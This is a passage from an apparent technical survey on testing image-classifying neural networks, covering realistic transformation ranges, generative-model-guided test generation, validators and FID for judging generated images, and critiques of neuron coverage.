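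Theau and Ducoffe based their angles on flight conditions. Up to 5 degrees of roll corresponds to ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, and 10 to 15 degrees corresponds to heavy turbulence. Airliners rarely bank beyond 30 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues also stopped at 30 degrees, but they did so to keep the images visually similar. For a tester, operating conditions are a better basis for the range than visual similarity, because they determine which angles will appear in the camera's images.

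DeepTest's ranges are harder to defend. Its brightness settings only brighten the image, by 10 to 100 levels, so no single transformation could have produced DeepXplore's slightly darker road. Its scaling goes up to a factor of 6. At that factor, if the frame stays the same size, the image shows only one thirty-sixth of the scene, which may not include the road.

If the range for a setting is too wide, some transformed images no longer match their original labels. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. In driving, even a moderate shift can change the correct steering angle. If the road appears further to the right, the car seems to have drifted left and should steer right. Bojarski and colleagues used this effect to train DAVE-2, adding shifted and rotated views with steering labels changed to bring the car back to its lane. A tester who shifts an image but keeps the old label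 may penalise a network for steering correctly.

Rotation also leaves empty corners, which take up about 15% of a square image at 30 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, and Theau and Ducoffe used a reflection of the picture. No camera produces either, so rotating a larger photograph and cropping it is better, if one is available.

The range of θ matters more for a search than for random sampling. Random settings spread over the whole range, but if the activation keeps rising with θ, gradient ascent moves to the edge of the range, where the images are least realistic. Stopping as soon as the neuron crosses its threshold can keep the change milder, for example at c = 1.43 instead of c = 2. The tester can also report the smallest setting that has an effect. Theau and Ducoffe did this for roll and found that about 15 degrees made the system fail on at least 90% of images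 taken close to the runway, while images from further away required about 30 degrees. A reader can then compare those angles with how far the aircraft really banks at each distance.

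## Using a learned image model as the constraint

Unlike rotation, changes such as making a road wet or removing sand from a beach have no simple formula. A tester can make them with a generative model, a network that has learned from many examples how to produce images. The model turns a latent vector z, usually much shorter than the list of pixels, into an image, gen(z). The tester keeps the weights of both networks fixed and searches over z for an image on which the target neuron's activation, f_n(gen(z)), is high. This works much like the search over an angle or a contrast factor, except that the effect of each number in z on the image is learned in training.

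### The gradient for a latent vector

The chain rule gives the slope for each latent number z_k as before, by adding up G_i · ∂gen_i/∂z_k over all the pixels, where G is the input gradient at the current image and gen_i is the value of pixel i. Software computes all these sums in one backward pass, from the neuron to the pixels and on through the generator to z. (For an idle ReLU neuron, f_n again has to be the pre-activation.)

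J is the table of all the rates ∂gen_i/∂z_k, with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. The latent gradient is JᵀG. A step of size s along it changes the image by about s · JJᵀG and raises the activation by s · ‖JᵀG‖² to first order. If the columns of J have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, JJᵀG is the projection of the input gradient onto the changes the generator can make. Real generators rarely meet this condition, so the search favours latent numbers that have a large effect on the pixels.

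Suppose a generator makes rows of four pixels from two numbers, where z₁ sets the overall brightness and z₂ sets how strongly light falls from the left:

gen(z) = (z₁ + 1.5z₂, z₁ + 0.5z₂, z₁ − 0.5z₂, z₁ − 1.5z₂)

For the four-pixel neuron with a constant of −2, the pre-activation is 2z₁ + 4z₂ − 2, so the latent gradient is (2, 4). A plain grey row, z = (0.5, 0), gives −1. One step with s = 0.05 moves z to (0.6, 0.2) and raises the pre-activation to 0. The pixels become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a row evenly shaded from left to right. No choice of z can produce the greedy pattern, in which the first and third pixels get brighter and the other two get darker.

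### Three kinds of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image. The encoder gives the tester a latent vector for any seed image straight away, and the trained model can also estimate how typical an image is of the training data. However, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes VAEs as too limited for complex images.

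A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. GANs tend to produce sharper images than VAEs, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so the tester has to search for the latent vector of a seed image.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often guided by a text prompt. Diffusion models can produce detailed images of many kinds of scene, but following the gradient through them takes a lot of computation because it has to pass back through every noise-removal step.

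### Searching a generator for one neuron

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator to improve activation maximisation, which had mostly produced unrecognisable images when it worked directly on pixels. They took a network that reconstructs photographs from 4,096 numbers inside an image classifier, trained partly with a discriminator. They then searched those numbers for the maximum of

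f_n(gen(z)) − λ‖z‖

with λ = 0.005. They also kept each number between zero and an upper limit based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially. A later version, described in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, replaced these hand-made limits with a learned model of plausible latent vectors.

The 2016 team also tested whether the images showed what the neuron had learned or only what the generator tended to produce. They trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one classifier, swapped the colours for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for neurons trained on these altered classes.

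A generator trained on ordinary photographs still produced scenes that no camera would record. Such scenes are useful for learning what a neuron detects, but they are a problem for a tester who needs realistic images. Searching over latent vectors makes unrealistic images less likely but does not rule them out.

The same work is relevant to the toy classifier that fails on clowns, where two neurons have to be high at once. Nguyen and colleagues found that when they added a second neuron's activation to the objective, the neuron that was easier to activate often dominated. For example, a search for "bell pepper" and "candle" could produce a bell pepper and no candles. They got more interesting mixtures by also penalising the difference between the two activations. A tester could do the same with the nose neuron and the red neuron.

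### DiG-IN and the fiddler crab

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, moved this search to Stable Diffusion. They used a version of the noise-removal process with no randomness after the start, so that the same starting noise and text input always give the same image. The search can then adjust three things:

- the starting noise
- the numerical encoding of the prompt, separately at each step
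- the encoding of an empty prompt, which the model uses for comparison, also separately at each step

Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so the software recomputes them as it works backwards.

DiG-IN can maximise or minimise any neuron in the classifier's last layer before the output. In one test without a seed image, the researchers maximised four neurons that all responded to some kind of water. The neurons' average activations on their own images ranged from 12.7 to 18.2, while their activations on each other's images were 2.67 at most. Raising one neuron's activation therefore need not raise those of similar neurons, as happened with the hartebeest and impala outputs.

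Augustin and colleagues' most useful example for testers is neuron 870 of a ResNet50 classifier. Earlier researchers had marked this neuron as responding to something other than the crab in pictures of fiddler crabs. Augustin and colleagues started from a real test photograph and changed it to raise or lower the neuron's activation, with a penalty for altering the crab.

| | Activation of neuron 870 | Confidence in "fiddler crab" |
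|---|---|---|
| Test photograph | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| DiG-IN, neuron maximised | 5.74 | 0.99 |
| DiG-IN, neuron minimised | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Earlier attack on pixels, neuron maximised | 9.76 | 0.00 |

Maximising the neuron's activation made the sandy background more prominent, and minimising it removed the sand. The crab stayed nearly the same in both images, but the classifier no longer recognised it without the sand. In a second photograph, confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.16. The pixel attack raised the activation further, but produced mostly artificial patterns that look little like sand.

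In this case, lowering the neuron's activation exposed the fault, while raising it only made the classifier more confident in the right answer. A tool that only maximises neuron coverage would probably have missed the fault, because the original photograph already activates the neuron and switching it off does not increase coverage.

Raising activations can also expose this kind of fault if the search starts from an image of a different class. Augustin and colleagues started from a photograph of a grey whale and raised a weighted combination of neurons associated with fireboats. The classifier's confidence in "fireboat" rose from 0.00 to 0.97. When they raised a combination associated with great white sharks, the water surface changed and the images were classified as sharks, even though they still showed a fireboat or an alligator.

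### Keeping the image a version of the seed

Testing requires the search to start from the seed image and preserve whatever determines that image's label, whereas just seeing what a neuron detects does not.

The first step is inversion, finding a latent vector z₀ whose image is as close as possible to the seed. A VAE's encoder estimates one directly. With a GAN, the tester can search for the z that minimises the squared difference between gen(z) and the seed. DiG-IN uses a language model to caption the seed photograph, finds starting noise that roughly reproduces the photograph, and then adjusts the encoding of the empty prompt at each denoising step to improve the match.

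Inversion is rarely exact, and even a small error can change the neuron's pre-activation. The usual four-pixel seed is (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The closest row that the two-number generator can make is (0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53), at z = (0.5, −0.02). No pixel is off by more than 0.09, but the pre-activation falls from −0.6 to −1.08. For another neuron, the same error could raise the pre-activation above 0 before the search started. The tester should therefore run the network on both the seed and the reconstruction, and measure the search's effect from the reconstruction's pre-activation.

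The next step is to limit how far the search moves from z₀, for instance by subtracting a multiple of ‖z − z₀‖² from the objective. Like a limit on pixel changes, this may still allow a short move that turns a 7 into a 1.

It is safer to specify which parts of the picture the search should preserve. For the crab, DiG-IN uses a segmentation tool to outline the animal and penalises changes inside the outline, both in the pixels and in the compressed image that Stable Diffusion works with, while the background can change freely. For a driving network, the tester would want to preserve the lanes and other vehicles but let the sky and road surface change. ControlNet, an add-on for diffusion models, can guide generation with a map that labels each region of the scene, which helps to keep objects in place. The map doesn't record details within a region, so a lane marking could still disappear if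 the whole surface is labelled "road".

### Adding a realism score to DeepXplore

Some tools search in pixel space and use a generative model only to judge how realistic an image is. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa did this with DeepXplore in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021). They were concerned that unrealistic images can raise neuron coverage. On one small digit classifier, DeepXplore's valid images covered 69% of the neurons, and adding its invalid ones raised this to 81%.

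They added a second term to DeepXplore's objective:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ · p(x)

A VAE computes p(x) by encoding the image and then calculating the probability its decoder assigns to the original pixels. Images similar to the training data should score high. The tool saves an image only if the networks give different outputs for it and p(x) is above a threshold. For handwritten digits, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothing.

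With 200 seed images, the new tool made 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore for digits, and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, a set of digits photographed in natural scenes. The difference was largest for the smallest digit classifier, for which the new tool made 29 valid images and DeepXplore made one. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

The same VAE guided the search and determined which images counted as valid, which favours the new tool. A different generative model might have given quite different totals. When Dola and colleagues checked DLFuzz's digit images, the VAE rejected 36% to 46% of them for three classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. A second model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of the images.

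The search can exploit the VAE's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Because it still changes individual pixels, it may find speckle that the VAE wrongly scores as realistic. The tester can limit this by keeping DeepXplore's own constraints.

The overview *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a later framework that extends the idea. It uses a generative model to check an image's overall features and measures of perceptual quality to check its pixels.

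### Changing the weather

DeepRoad, a 2018 tool for testing driving networks, used a GAN instead of DeepTest's rain and fog filters. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) cites it as an early use of GANs to make meaningful changes such as different weather. Like DeepTest, DeepRoad relies on a metamorphic relation, in this case that the steering should stay about the same when only the weather changes. It looks for wrong steering and does not try to raise any particular neuron's activation.

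A GAN can learn effects that are hard to draw by hand, such as snow settling on the verge but not on the road. But it could also move a lane marking or erase a car while redrawing the scene, in which case the relation no longer holds. A fog filter is cruder but leaves everything in place.

### HyNeA

HyNeA, the tool Weissl and colleagues built in 2026, adapts a diffusion model separately for each test and doesn't start from a real photograph.

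1. Generate an image from random noise and, for ImageNet classes, check that the classifier recognises the intended class.
2. Copy parts of the diffusion model and connect the copies to the original through layers whose weights are all zero, so that they have no effect at first.
3. Feed the classifier's output into the added network, generate the image again, and measure how far the new output is from a chosen wrong answer and how far the pixels are from the first image.
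4. Adjust the weights of the added network to reduce both distances, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the classifier makes a mistake.

On three ImageNet classifiers, every HyNeA image changed the classifier's prediction. HyNeA needed an average of 17 to 25 classifier evaluations per image, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, which searches a GAN's latent space without gradients. The difference in time was much smaller, with averages of 64 to 98 seconds for HyNeA and 109 to 121 for Mimicry, because HyNeA has to send each gradient back through the whole diffusion process. HyNeA also succeeded every time on a facial attribute classifier and on an object detector for road scenes.

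A changed answer is a fault only if the image still shows the original class. Human raters thought it did in 78.7% of their judgements of HyNeA's images, so HyNeA's 100% success rate overstates how many faults it found. Mimicry did much worse with the raters, at 28.7%.

HyNeA also loosens the constraint because it trains extra weights that alter how the generator works, whereas DiG-IN changes the inputs to a fixed generator. With enough training, those weights could make the generator produce images that the original model would never make. The penalty on pixel changes, the early stop and a low learning rate make this less likely. Higher learning rates visibly damaged the images, while very low ones took up to 20 minutes per test.

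### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

Merabishvili and colleagues studied a simpler control, called truncation, which many GANs already offer. It moves a latent vector w towards the average latent vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, and smaller values usually give more typical but less varied images. In the two-number example, the search had reached (0.6, 0.2), where the pre-activation is 0. If the average is (0.5, 0), truncating with ψ = 0.6 moves this point to (0.56, 0.12) and lowers the pre-activation to −0.4. Truncation may therefore undo some of the increase in activation, especially for a neuron that responds to unusual images. It also moves the result towards the average image, which may look nothing like the seed. A tester who wants to stay near the seed could replace w̄ with the seed's latent vector.

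The study used truncation to look for classifier errors, without gradients. One method mixed a truncated image with one from a rival class until the classifier's output changed. For handwritten digits, two people judged 11 of 25 images valid at ψ = 1, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. The gain from 11 to 20 is encouraging, but with 25 images per setting, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Variety, measured by the average perceptual distance between images, fell by about a fifth between ψ = 1 and ψ = 0.6.

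The other method lowered ψ until the answer changed. This was very efficient on pictures of clothing, where 93 starting vectors produced 25 valid errors. On digits, it produced only 19 from 499 vectors, while mixing with a ψ chosen separately for each vector produced 15 from 161. Neither method was better on every dataset.

### Which methods target neurons

| Method | What the search changes | Starting image | Target |
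|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues (2016) | Latent vector | None | Neuron activation |
| DiG-IN | Starting noise and text encodings | Real photograph or generated image | Neuron activation, a chosen class or disagreement |
| DeepXplore with a VAE | Pixels | Real image | Neuron activation and disagreement |
| DeepRoad | Weather | Real road image | Wrong output |
| HyNeA | Weights of an added network | Generated image | Wrong output |
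| Truncation study | Latent vector | Generated image | Wrong output |

Of these, only DiG-IN uses a generator to raise a chosen neuron's activation starting from a real photograph, and Augustin and colleagues built it to explain classifiers. A coverage tester could use it on neurons that no test has activated, though running a full diffusion process at every step would take a lot of compute for thousands of neurons. HyNeA could also target a neuron, since it accepts any objective with a usable gradient.

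### What the generator can get wrong

A generator is limited by its training images. If they contain no clowns, it will probably not produce the clown that makes the toy classifier fail. This is a particular problem when the generator and the classifier learn from the same data, because both then have the same gaps. Dola and colleagues interpret a low VAE score as a sign that the classifier had too few similar training images. A real photograph of a clown could score low for that reason, and the tool would then discard a valid test that exposes a fault.

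A generative model's score can also be a poor measure of how typical an image is. Dola and colleagues mention that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs can give higher scores to the street digits in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. They chose their datasets partly to avoid this problem.

The search may change an image's correct label without the tester noticing. In one DiG-IN experiment, Augustin and colleagues started from the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron" and looked for images on which two classifiers disagreed. One classifier was based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the other was a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet. The search produced a picture of waffles, which the CLIP classifier labelled a waffle iron with a confidence of 1.00, while ConvNeXt's confidence in that label was 0.01. A tester who took the correct label from the prompt would have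 counted this as an error by ConvNeXt, although the CLIP classifier was wrong.

Finally, the generator may cause the error. Its images can contain faint textures that people overlook but a classifier responds to, and a search that follows the classifier's gradient may strengthen them. Checking the reconstructed seed catches textures present from the start, but not those the search adds.

The best check is to look for the same fault in real photographs. Augustin and colleagues searched a large image collection for pictures of waffles and found that the CLIP classifier made the same mistake on real photographs. A tester could also collect photographs of fiddler crabs on mud or rock and see whether the classifier still recognises them.

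## How people and programs judge whether generated images are valid

A generated image that makes a classifier fail is evidence of a fault only if it is valid and keeps the seed's correct label. Testers can ask people to check this or use a validator, a program that scores each image and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. Most validators check only validity, so they accept an image of a 7 that has turned into a valid 1.

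### Human raters

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) showed each image to two paid raters, who picked a class such as "5" or an option such as "not a handwritten digit". A rater who picked any class judged the image valid, and one who picked the seed's class also judged that the image had kept the seed's label.

The share of images judged valid depends on how a study treats disagreements between raters. Riccio and Tonella discarded images that raters disagreed about. For one generator, the raters agreed on only 10 of 20 photographs and called 6 of those 10 valid, a rate of 60%. Counting the disagreements as failures would give 30%. Ambiguous images are more likely to divide the raters, so discarding them probably makes the generator's rate too high. Weissl and colleagues instead offered an "unsure" option and reported its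 share separately. They also asked for a realism score from 0 to 1, because people can often recognise the object in a cartoon that would make a poor test image.

Judging some images requires expertise. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that uses neural networks to find defects in photographs of power-grid equipment. The company tests these networks by adding artificial snow, rain and fog to the photographs. Trained labellers could spot distorted images, but they could not reliably tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked, so the company's experts rechecked every image the labellers had approved.

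People can also reject an image of a scene that could really occur. Ghobari and colleagues count a snowy image as invalid if a white-out hides the equipment even from experts, though a Canadian blizzard could produce the same view. Such an image is useless for measuring accuracy, since nobody can tell whether the equipment has a defect, but it could show whether the system reports that its view is blocked.

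Raters also pass photographs with invisible noise, so a high validity score from people doesn't show that a change is a realistic transformation.

### Reconstruction error

Many validators reconstruct each image with a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier, then measure how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The difference should be larger for images unlike the training data.

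Suppose an autoencoder can produce only rows of four pixels whose brightness changes in equal steps, including steps of zero, and always returns the row closest to its input. The usual seed, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), comes back as (0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53), with a total squared error of 0.018. An all-black row, like one from a photo taken with the lens cap on, comes back exactly, with an error of 0. An error threshold of 0.01 would therefore reject the seed and accept the black row.

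The validators SelfOracle and DAIV set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images, and the tester decides what share of ordinary images it may reject. Riccio and Tonella set this to 0.01%. DAIV, which Dola and colleagues added to DeepXplore, needs a second dataset to set its threshold. For digits, they used clothing pictures. This method works badly for varied photographs. When Riccio and Tonella used celebrity faces as the second set for ImageNet, the scores for the two sets overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

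### Density under a generative model

Some generative models, such as PixelCNN++, directly compute how probable an image is. A valid image may still get a low probability because the training data contained few similar images.

An invalid image can also have a high density. In a crude model where each of 784 pixels varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve, the most probable single image is uniform grey. An image drawn from the model typically has a log density 392 lower, so the grey image's density is about 10¹⁷⁰ times as high. A validator that only rejects low densities would accept the grey image.

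We can't tell how a validator will classify altered digits by testing it on images of clothing. Dola and colleagues' autoencoder and PixelCNN++ each misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary digits and clothing images, but their results on DLFuzz's altered digits differed widely.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception-V3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and FID compares the means and spreads of these numbers across the two sets:

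FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the lists of means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the tables of variances and covariances, and Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Lower values mean the sets are more similar. If each image is described by only one number, the formula becomes (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Suppose half the real images have the value 8 and half have 12, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. If three quarters of the generated images have the value 10, an eighth have 6 and an eighth have 14, their mean and standard deviation are the same. The distance is then 0, even though no generated image has the same value as a real one.

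FID also depends on what Inception-V3 learned from ImageNet's classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues substantially lowered FID without improving the images, by matching how often the generated and real sets received each ImageNet label. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) warns about using FID on datasets very different from ImageNet, such as faces.

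FID scores can match human judgements of realism poorly. *HYPE* (2019) reports a rank correlation of −0.029 between the two, where −1 would be perfect agreement. In a much larger experiment for *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 people on images from 41 generative models. On three of the four datasets, people found diffusion models' images the hardest to tell from real ones, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Replacing FID's Inception-V3 network with DINOv2, which was trained without labels, resolved the mismatch.

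Even a better distance measure would not show which individual images to discard. It could also penalise a good test set. Foggy road scenes should differ from a mostly sunny training set, so a large distance may just mean that the tester has covered new conditions.

### Five generators compared

Riccio and Tonella used 220 human raters and both validators to compare five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD changes latent vectors, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative model's early layers. DeepJanus traces a digit as a set of curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

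Each tool made 100 failing images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 100 from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet. The seeds came from one class per dataset, "5" for MNIST and SVHN and "pizza" for ImageNet. In each cell, the first figure is the share of images raters judged valid, and the second is the share of those that kept their label.

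| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

DeepXplore's images were less often valid than DLFuzz's on every dataset, but on SVHN its images kept their labels more often than any other tool's. Riccio and Tonella attribute the invalid images to DeepXplore's larger pixel changes. Its lighting rule, which allows only uniform changes in brightness, turned some seed images almost completely white or black, so the rule isn't enough to keep images valid without a limit on the total change.

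They attribute the generative tools' invalid images to gaps in the latent space, where a small move can lead to an image that makes no sense. Unlike Feature Perturbations, SINVAD doesn't keep the model's internal activations within the range seen in training, which may explain the difference on ImageNet. DeepJanus needs a good way to describe its images. Curves suit handwritten digits, but on SVHN they produced black-and-white outlines without the photographs' colours and background.

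People judged 61% of DeepJanus's house numbers valid, but DAIV rejected all of them and SelfOracle accepted only one. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including SINVAD's incoherent ones. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the validators' autoencoders had learned so many colours and textures that they could reconstruct almost any image.

The results for DeepXplore's handwritten digits were even worse. Raters agreed on 93 of the 100 images and called 75 of those valid. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 and accepted all 18 that the raters had rejected, so it matched the raters on only 10 of the 93 images. SelfOracle did nearly as badly. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so a readable digit on a grey background differs from the autoencoder's training images, whereas a nearly black picture may be easy to reconstruct.

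On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella's presentation slides give 75% agreement for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle. The slides also report that people judged 88% of the images valid, and that 69% of the valid images kept their labels. Because most of the images were valid, a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, more often than either validator.

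### Which generative model to use

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on five tasks. All three used the same search algorithm, which mutated and recombined latent vectors without using gradients. The researchers collected two ratings per image from a total of 364 people. They left out automated validators because these don't check whether an image keeps its intended label.

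Each model started with 100 seed images, and the search used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. The table shows how many failing images were valid and kept their label at the larger of two mutation sizes.

| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

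Diffusion models did best on varied photographs and worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on colour pictures adapted poorly to greyscale ones. Diffusion models also took one to two seconds per image, while the VAEs and GANs took at most 21 milliseconds.

Failures alone would have given a misleading ranking. On SVHN, the diffusion model turned all 95 usable seeds into images that the classifier got wrong. Both raters accepted only 22 of them as house numbers, and just 4 kept their label. (These validity rates aren't directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because Maryam and colleagues kept the images that divided the raters in the total.)

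### Combining programs with human labels

Comparing a generated image with its seed makes a validator more likely to notice a changed label. Many studies make this comparison crudely. Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing describes checks based on the average pixel distance between generated images and their originals, which measures closeness rather than validity. Ghobari and colleagues' tool, HiL-TV, combines 13 comparisons, including changes in texture, differences between the objects a segmentation network finds, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

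1. People label a small share of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. The tool trains a simple classifier to predict these labels from the 13 scores.
3. It accepts the classifier's verdict on every remaining pair for which the confidence is high enough.
4. People label some of the uncertain pairs. The tool retrains the classifier and returns to step 3 until no pairs remain.

The researchers tested it on 6,493 altered power-grid photographs and 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images.

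| | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% |

The overall accuracy includes the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct. In the first row, the program labelled 80.5% of the pairs and made all the errors, so its own accuracy was about 95%. In the last row, the overall accuracy was 99% mainly because people labelled most of the pairs. The program's accuracy on the small share left to it was about 94%.

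With equal numbers of human labels, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy. Using several scores instead of one improved accuracy by 4.6% over a validator based on visual similarity and by 15% over one based on reconstruction error. Asking for more labels during the process improved accuracy by another 7.5%. The real task may be harder, because the researchers discarded about 13% of the power-grid images when labellers disagreed and simulated the human answers from the stored labels.

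### What invalid and relabelled images do to a test

An invalid or relabelled image can cause a false alarm. If we take the human ratings of DeepXplore's SVHN images at face value, about 0.77 × 0.79 = 61% of the reported errors were real. Riccio and Tonella had modified DeepXplore to test one network against the seed's label, so it no longer compared several networks, which protects against relabelled images.

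Automated validators reject few images that no longer show the intended class. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that changes the curves of handwritten digits. SelfOracle, an automated validator, accepted about 95% of the tool's images. Ten people recognised about 90% as digits, but only about 70% as the intended digit.

Retraining on a false alarm can introduce a new fault. If a search changes a 5 into a 1 and the developer adds the image to the training set with the label "5", the network learns to misclassify a digit it had classified correctly. Both validators accepted all of SINVAD's SVHN images, so they would not have filtered out such examples.

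Invalid images can also inflate neuron coverage, and not only in the small digit classifier mentioned earlier. Dola and colleagues tested eight networks with three tools and four coverage measures, and found that invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons.

The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on which tests the autoencoder classified as invalid. The autoencoder rejected 42% of the tests on average, and in Riccio and Tonella's study the same kind of validator rejected many digits that people could read. Some of the extra coverage may therefore come from valid images.

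### Constraining the search or filtering its output

A tester can limit the search to allowed changes, reject invalid images afterwards, or do both. Filtering alone works poorly when valid images are rare. Suppose a filter accepts 95% of valid images and 5% of invalid ones. If only 1 in 100 candidates is valid, about 16% of the accepted images will be valid. If limiting the search raises the valid share to 80%, almost 99% of the images accepted by the same filter will be valid.

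When Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective instead of using it only to filter tests, the time per valid test fell for seven of the eight networks and rose from 5.4 to 5.7 minutes for the eighth.

Generated images still need a final check even when the generator is constrained. Maryam and colleagues kept each latent number within the range seen in training and found this essential for validity, but no model produced more than 15 usable SVHN tests from 100 seeds. Riccio and Tonella suggest stopping pixel changes once an image is too far from its seed. This would rule out DeepXplore's nearly white pictures, but it has the usual drawbacks of limiting pixel changes. A brightness limit based on the lighting where the camera will be used seems better.

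The final check should not reuse the score that guided the search, because the search may have exploited that score's mistakes. Human raters avoid this problem. If they can't review every image, the tester should start with the apparent failures and any images intended for retraining, then add a random sample of the images the validator rejected to estimate how many valid tests are being discarded.

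## Whether raising neuron activations finds more faults

DeepXplore can find errors just by searching for disagreement, so its neuron term is only worth having if it adds something. The case for it rests on three claims:

1. Each neuron encodes its own rule, such as "respond to a nose".
2. A test set that activates more neurons therefore exercises more of the network's rules.
3. Exercising more rules exposes more faults.

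### Does each neuron encode its own rule?

Pei and colleagues took this claim from earlier research, which they describe as showing that a neuron tends to extract a specific feature independently of other neurons. They then compared the neurons that pairs of images activated in LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons by their count. They used 100 pairs showing the same digit and 100 showing different digits.

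| | Active neurons per image | Active neurons shared by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 |

A second image of the same digit therefore activates about 10 neurons that the first did not, and an image of a different digit activates about 38 such neurons. Coverage rises with the variety of digits in a test set, which is a point in its favour.

But this doesn't show that each neuron has its own rule. A classifier has to give different outputs for a 4 and an 8, so some of its activations must differ whatever its neurons encode. Different digits also share more activated neurons than the roughly 26 that two images would share if each activated 84 at random.

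Harel-Canada and colleagues object that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. They point to a neuron, visualised by Olah and colleagues, that responds to cats, foxes and cars. One photograph of a cat can cover this neuron, which then counts as tested even if no test has checked its response to cars. Suppose five neurons each respond to two unrelated features. Five images could cover all the neurons but leave half the features untested, and a search for idle neurons would have none left to target.

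Idle neurons seem worth looking at even if the claim isn't exactly true. A line of code may also handle several cases, and programmers still want to know if it has never run. In the same way, an idle neuron shows that something in the network is untested. But it doesn't follow that a test set with 80% coverage is better than one with 70%.

A tester could also focus on later layers, where Harel-Canada and colleagues say a neuron is more likely to encode a distinct feature. But the last layers of image networks are mostly fully connected, and Pei and colleagues excluded fully connected layers when they reported 100% coverage.

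### Does activating more neurons exercise more rules?

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, coverage would not measure how neurons combine. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single image containing both covers both neurons, but the tester never learns what the network does at a stop sign on an empty road. In the clown example, the tests instead miss the combination. Both test sets reach full neuron coverage. If each of LeNet-5's 268 neurons can be on or off, there are about 5 × 10⁸⁰ possible combinations, and testing only the one with every neuron on gives 100% coverage.

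The result also depends heavily on the activation threshold. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' study, the unaltered test images covered 96% of the neurons in DenseNet121, a photograph classifier, at a threshold of 0, but 13% at 0.2 and 0.16% at 0.75. There is no clear reason to treat any of these figures as the share of the network's rules that the images exercised.

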